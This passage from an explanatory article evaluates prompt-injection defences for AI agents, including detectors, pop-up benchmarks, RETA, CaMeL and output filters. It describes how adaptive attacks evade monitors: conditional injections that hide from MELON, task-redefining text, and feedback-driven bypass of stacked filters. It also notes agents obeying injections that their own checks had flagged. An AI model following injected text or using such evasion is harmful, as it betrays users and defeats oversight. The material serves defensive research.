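| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, so the search had little protection to overcome. The search's effect is clearer with PIGuard and MELON, which stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but let the search succeed in 71% and 89% of cases, respectively. Half of the successful searches needed no more than about 20 attempts with Prompt Guard, Model Armor or MELON in place, and no more than 46 with PIGuard, compared with 13 for an undefended agent.

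GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case without any defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a company procedure that required the action the attacker wanted. A classifier that caught these would also flag many genuine notes.

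The researchers attacked DataSentinel differently, by training a language model to write injections. They gave the protected system one task, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and tried to make it detect spam instead. The attack got past DataSentinel every time, and the system did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without a defence. One successful injection redefined the original task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so that positive or negative feeling became evidence about whether the text was spam.

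The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence. When the researchers gave the attacker a description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%. The search soon found conditional injections, which included an instruction to ignore them if the agent was only summarising, so the repeated tool call that MELON looks for never appeared.

Combining detectors did not solve the problem either. The researchers still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

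An earlier study, by Zhan and colleagues in 2025, reached a similar result. They tested eight published defences against indirect prompt injection, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026).

### What human attackers achieved

*The Attacker Moves Second* also included a competition with $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people. Entrants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. They did not know whether a defence was in place, but they beat all 40 challenges.

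Human entrants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The entrants together succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all of them succeeded on 75%. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore still fail against a skilled person.

A much smaller share of individual submissions worked, and the share varied by defence. MELON lowered it in five of six model settings, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Prompt Guard, it was higher in five of the six, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompt Guard cannot have made the agent easier to attack, so the increase probably comes from differences between the entrants or from practice. Each comparison covers only one pair of tasks. Even so, MELON seems to make any single attempt less likely to succeed, though Prompt Guard showed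 no such benefit.

A low attack success rate per attempt helps against someone who plants one injection on a web page and never sees what visiting agents do, but much less against someone who can practise in private. Anyone can download Prompt Guard, build an agent around it and refine an injection before publishing it.

### Pop-ups that look harmless

With these results in mind, WARD's developers trained it against an attacker that revises its injections. In their own tests, an attacker with ten attempts per case beat the two versions of WARD in 3.1% and 5.6% of cases. Cao and colleagues also tried the adaptive text attacks from the testing platform PIArena. These succeeded about 92% of the time against Prompt Guard and the input cleaner PromptArmor, 46% against DataSentinel and 3% against WARD. A detector that blocked everything would score 0% on this test, so the 3% does not show how many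 harmless documents WARD would have blocked.

WARD did much worse when another group designed the attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduced AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark of 360 pages. Half are for agents that receive only a screenshot, and half are for browser agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

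Each page shows a pop-up in front of a picture of a real website. The pop-up asks the visitor to pass a security check, sign in again or grant a permission. Its text is not openly hostile, but its button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls, and the link's address appears only in the page's code. The agent counts as compromised if it requests the file, types into the attacker's sign-in form or grants the permission before the defence intervenes.

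The adaptive attacker receives a description of the defence and sees its responses, but not its code or weights. In each round, a language model rewrites the pop-up's title, text and button, and can also choose from a few backgrounds. The search lasts at most ten rounds, including a first round with the original page. Zhang and colleagues then ran the agent three more times on the attacker's best page. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent was compromised, for some of the defences.

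| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| Classifier on image features | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

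Across all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent, but between 89% and 92% of runs without a defence were already compromised on the fixed pages. Most detectors hardly reacted to those pages, so they gave little protection for the adaptive attack to remove. The image classifier never raised an alarm on them, yet compromise still rose by five or six percentage points after the search. That increase must come mainly from more persuasive pop-ups, since the attacker had no alarms to avoid.

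SnapGuard did catch attacks on the fixed pages, but nearly all its alarms there came from the check for plain pictures. On browser agents, a uniform border around the page often triggered this check, so SnapGuard was reacting to the layout of the test pages rather than to anything dangerous in the pop-up. A busier background can raise a picture's variance above the threshold, which probably explains much of the rise from 15.9% to 80.6%. Du and colleagues had found that SnapGuard kept working when they added random noise to screenshots, but adding random noise doesn't test it against an attacker who searches for a weakness.

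WARD, by contrast, missed nearly all of the fixed AdaptiveVPI pages, before any search began. It had cut compromise to 0% on pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, but those pop-ups openly state the malicious task. Training against rewritten injections had evidently not prepared it for pop-ups with no visible malicious request.

Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel perturbations, so their results do not show how well screenshot detectors withstand an attacker who computes pixel changes to evade them. Such attacks are a concern because a 2017 study, cited in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed that one altered picture could fool both an image classifier and the detector meant to protect it.

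The agents in the main tests ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and the same model wrote the adaptive attacks. A stronger agent might refuse more often, and a stronger attacker might produce more effective attack pages. The pages that worked on Qwen also compromised two other open models, at average rates between 84% and 95%, but the study did not include a leading commercial model.

### The price in false alarms

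A defender can train on new attacks too. Zhang and colleagues retrained the larger version of WARD on the AdaptiveVPI pages, and the compromise rate fell to 0% for both screenshot and browser agents. They then made harmless versions of the pages by replacing the pop-ups with legitimate notices and removing the malicious links. The original WARD flagged 1.1% of these pages, while the retrained version flagged 38.9% for screenshot agents and 76.7% for browser agents. The retrained version also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, where the original flagged none.

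The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. This is hard to avoid when hostile and harmless pop-ups look so similar. Real websites also tell visitors that a session has expired, and the hostile notice is dangerous because of where its button leads. A detector that relies on appearance has to miss many of these attacks or flag many ordinary pages.

Even the 0% may not hold against a new search, and the study reports none against the retrained detector. The rates before retraining are for the fixed pages, so the 0% is probably for those pages too, and the detector had trained on them.

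Other defences also raised false alarms. DeAction, which compares each action the agent proposes with the user's request, was among the more effective defences on the AdaptiveVPI pages, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent. With the screenshot agent, it did so in only five of 60.

In the AgentDojo tests, PIGuard resisted the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro better than the other classifiers, but it cut the share of completed user tasks from 74% to 39%. The researchers doubted that such detectors would keep even their modest resistance if operators adjusted them to an acceptable false alarm rate. Prompt Guard barely reduced task completion but stopped almost no attacks.

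How much PIGuard reduces an agent's performance on harmless tasks may depend on the set-up. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested it on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The agent completed 63.9% of harmless tasks with PIGuard and 61.9% without it.

An agent checks many pages in one task, so a tolerable error rate per page can become intolerable per task. SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots in its developers' tests. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten screenshots would be

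1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78%.

Real errors tend to cluster on certain sites, which would lower this figure for most tasks and raise it for tasks on those sites. Operators should therefore measure how many whole tasks a detector interrupts on the sites their users visit.

### Training the agent to check its task

He and colleagues argue that detectors fail because they judge text that the attacker can reword. The user's request is a more stable reference because the attacker cannot change it. Their defence, RETA, trains the agent's own model to write a short check before it acts. The model must point out any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect it, then confirm that its next tool call follows from the user's request alone.

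Training has two stages. In the first, a language model, the attacker, learns to write injections that hijack an undefended agent. It gets an extra reward when an injection uses a strategy that earlier ones did not. Without this reward, the attacker kept repeating a few successful patterns, and a model trained on them failed against other patterns. In the second stage, the agent's model trains on the successful injections and gets rewards for avoiding the attacker's task, completing the user's task and writing a check that is sound.

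The researchers tested RETA and several older defences with fixed attacks and with six adaptive methods. The table gives average success rates for Qwen3-4B. MetaSecAlign is an earlier defence that also trains the model to resist instructions in tool results.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 61.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 63.9% |
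| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% |

PIGuard blocked most of the fixed attacks but gave no protection against the adaptive ones. RETA did equally well against both. On a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 14.2% to 3.8%. Under adaptive attack, the agent on Qwen3-4B completed 55.8% of its users' tasks with RETA, compared with 57.5% without a defence.

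RETA has the best results against adaptive attacks among the defences here that preserve the agent's ordinary work, but these results come from its developers and a small test, with only 40 cases per model for each attack method. The most successful method succeeded in three of 40 cases on Qwen3-4B, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%.

The attacks were also weaker than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They succeeded in 32.1% of cases on the undefended Qwen3-4B, even though He and colleagues had chosen cases where that model was vulnerable. The earlier search succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases on undefended models. Against MetaSecAlign, which both studies tested, adaptive attacks succeeded in 12.5% of cases here and 96% in the earlier study, which used a larger model. RETA has not been tested against the earlier search at full strength, which could succeed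 considerably more often.

In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model's written check correctly described an instruction as untrustworthy, but the model then carried it out. In others, the model rejected information that the user's task required. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay a bill expects it to take the amount from the bill, and that amount arrives in the same tool result as any injection.

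RETA also requires control over the model's training, which an operator who rents a closed model usually does not have. Its tests covered text but not images. Like the cleaners that check text against the user's request, RETA does little against false information, such as a wrong price on the guesthouse page.

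## What do filters add when an agent's permissions are also limited?

A filter reduces the number of injections that reach the model, and limits on the agent's permissions reduce the damage from those that get through. Developers often argue that an imperfect filter is acceptable because it is only one layer among several. This argument is sound if the other layers would work without the filter, but much weaker if they are also filters or if the agent can still access something its operator can't risk losing.

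### Combining two filters

Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both (10% × 10%). But an injection worded as a routine office procedure is hard for any text classifier to catch, so similar filters tend to miss the same attacks. If the second filter misses half of what the first missed, 5% of attacks get past both. If it misses all of them, 10% still get through and the second filter adds only false alarms.

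An attacker can also beat the two filters one at a time. Even if the filters' errors are independent, random attempts would need about 100 tries on average to pass both. But an attacker who can see which filter raised the alarm could do it in about 20, using about ten to find a wording that passes one filter and another ten to vary only the parts that this filter ignores until the other accepts it too. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* exploit feedback in a similar way, and stacked detectors failed to stop them.

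A filter that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed, but the actual figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A low average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks that are easy to attack.

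### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed figures. Anthropic uses "probes" to flag apparent injections in tool results before the model acts on them. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The safeguards in the table are the probes alone for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browser use.

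| Test | Model | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, without safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
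| Computer use | Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |

The coding attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. The table shows results for the stronger of its two versions. Gray Swan trained this version on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers these conditions far more generous to the attacker than real ones.

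The probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by almost four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. The probes would therefore help mainly against an attacker who can try only once.

On Sonnet 5, which resisted attacks best of the three models when no safeguards were used, the probes cut successful attacks by only 19%. If the model and the probes made independent errors, the probes should have removed about the same proportion of successful attacks from every model. One explanation is that attacks subtle enough to succeed against Sonnet 5 are also hard for the probes to detect. The probes may also work less well with that model.

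Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In this test, a separate classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on the diverted requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

In the browser test, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in auto mode. But Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would fare against attackers who adapt to it. Even with no breaches in 110 scenarios, the true breach rate could be as high as about 2.7%. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the tool-call classifier "independently", since one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. A single convincing pretext might still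 get past both, and Anthropic did not search for one in this test.

Better filters can stop many more attacks. In an earlier browser test with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic found that its original safeguards lowered the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, which ran without injection-specific safeguards. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The rate in the September card was 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

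Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this benchmark occurred in graphical computer use, where 4.1% of attacks succeeded. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the same weakness in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Text cleaning also gives the least protection to agents that work from the screen.

### A framework that cleans both text and images

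*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes filters for text and images. A text sanitiser uses a small classifier and pattern rules to find suspicious passages, which it rewrites or removes. An image sanitiser extracts text with OCR, reads the metadata and looks for anomalies in the vectors that an image encoder produces for each patch. It then blurs or covers the patches it rates least trustworthy.

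The framework records the source and a trust score for each piece of content. It filters the assembled prompt again before the model reads it, and another component checks the model's answer before the agent acts. If untrusted content influenced the answer too strongly, the model has to produce a new one.

Syed and colleagues report that the framework detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering and 66% for safety training. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%. But they name no test dataset, do not say how many attacks they used, and give no false alarm rate for the detector. They also report no test against an adaptive attacker, so the 94% is weak evidence of how the framework would perform in use.

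Parts of the design are also doubtful. The framework uses a kind of image encoder that normally works on a shrunken picture, so it would miss most data hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels. The framework also limits the model's attention to untrusted content, which requires access to the model's internals. One of the prototype's models is GPT-4o-mini, used through OpenAI's API, which does not provide that access.

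### Separating reading from acting

Other defences do not need to recognise the injection at all. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses one model to plan the task and another to read untrusted content. For the guesthouse request, the planning model might write this program:

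```
page   = open_page(guesthouse)
prices = read(page, "room prices")
friend = find_contact("Ana")
send_email(friend, prices)
```

The planning model receives the user's request but never the page. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the page and returns the prices. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against rules that people wrote in advance.

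An instruction on the page to email a stranger can't add a step to the program, however persuasive it is. But text on the page can still make the reading model return a false price, which the agent will then send to the friend. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the flow of data, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true.

Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less flexible. On AgentDojo, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do what this email asks", in which the untrusted content is supposed to determine the actions. Someone also has to write and maintain the permission rules.

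CaMeL's separation of the planning model from the reading model works for images as well as text, provided that only the reading model sees them. An adversarial perturbation might take full control of the reading model, but that model has no tools and can only return a wrong value. If the agent extracts data hidden in a file, that data also has to go to the reading model. Sending it to the planning model would let untrusted content influence the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

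Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen to choose each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having a planning model write the whole plan before it sees the screen, including branches for what might appear there. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An attacker could not add new steps but could still alter the screen to make the agent follow the wrong branch. For example, if the plan includes accepting a cookie notice when one appears, a fake notice could trigger that click.

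### Narrow permissions and user confirmation

An operator can get some of the same protection more simply by limiting the agent's tools. The guesthouse agent needs to open web pages and send one email. If its software allows email only to the friend's address, an injection can't make the agent email the user's data to anyone else. The web browser needs limits too, because an agent can leak data by including it in the URL of a page it opens.

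Narrow permissions work best for tasks that the operator can foresee. An agent that books travel can't work from a fixed list of websites if its user wants the cheapest room anywhere. Each exception to the agent's limits makes it more useful but also expands what an attacker can make it do through an injection.

User confirmation lets the agent keep its tools but requires a person to approve sensitive actions. This takes time, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests. It also works only when the user can see the danger. A user may notice an unfamiliar recipient but not a false room price. Confirmation also would not expose the altered product pictures that Han and colleagues tested, because a user who had asked for a lamp would be asked to approve buying a lamp.

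### Checking what the agent sends

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found that a filter on the model's responses was the only single defence to survive a long series of attacks.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing three secrets: an access token, a database identifier and an escalation code. A second copy of the model acted as the attacker, writing ten prompts per round and using the responses to improve the next ones. They tested each defence for up to 500 rounds, or until a response revealed nearly everything.

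Input sanitisation, which combined pattern rules with a language-model classifier, was the first to fail, after 39 rounds. Written instructions not to reveal secrets lasted 49 rounds, and marking user input as data lasted 84. The two strongest defences within the prompt failed after 247 and 277 rounds. The output filter, which blocked any response containing text from the system prompt, had no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks.

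That result is limited because the filter and the scoring checked for much the same thing. The scoring counted a leak only if a response contained one of the secrets, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt. The filter blocked text copied from that prompt, so it removed almost anything that could have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret the model encoded, reworded or spelled out letter by letter.

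The filter also worked from a list of exact strings to protect. An operator can make such a list for passwords and access keys, but not for everything confidential in a mailbox. A harmful action, such as a payment to the wrong account, may contain no secret. The nearest equivalent for actions is a list of what the agent may do, such as which recipients it may email. Deep and colleagues tested direct attacks by chatbot users, not instructions planted in content that an agent reads. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

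The same study supports layering more strongly than its main conclusion suggests. With all the defences except the output filter combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret was worth 0.30, so none of the three secrets appeared in full. Each defence had failed within 300 rounds when used alone, but together they lasted all 500. This was a single run against one attacker, and it would not have detected encoded secrets either.

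### What official guidance recommends

Official advice treats filters as secondary. David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to use ordinary code to restrict what a model can do, and to keep privileged tools away from it while it processes content from outsiders. The post suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. NIST suggests giving different models different permissions, or letting models reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

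The value of a filter then depends on what an injection could still do within those limits. If N is the number of injections an agent meets that would work without a filter, p the share that the filter misses and h the average harm from each success, the expected harm is

N × p × h.

A filter makes injections less likely to succeed, and narrower permissions reduce the harm each success can do. Suppose an agent meets 200 injections a year and its filter misses 10% of them. If the agent can only email room prices to a friend, the result might be 20 misleading emails a year, compared with 200 without the filter. If it can forward the whole mailbox to anyone, even one success could be a disaster, and a filter that misses only 1% would still let through two a year.
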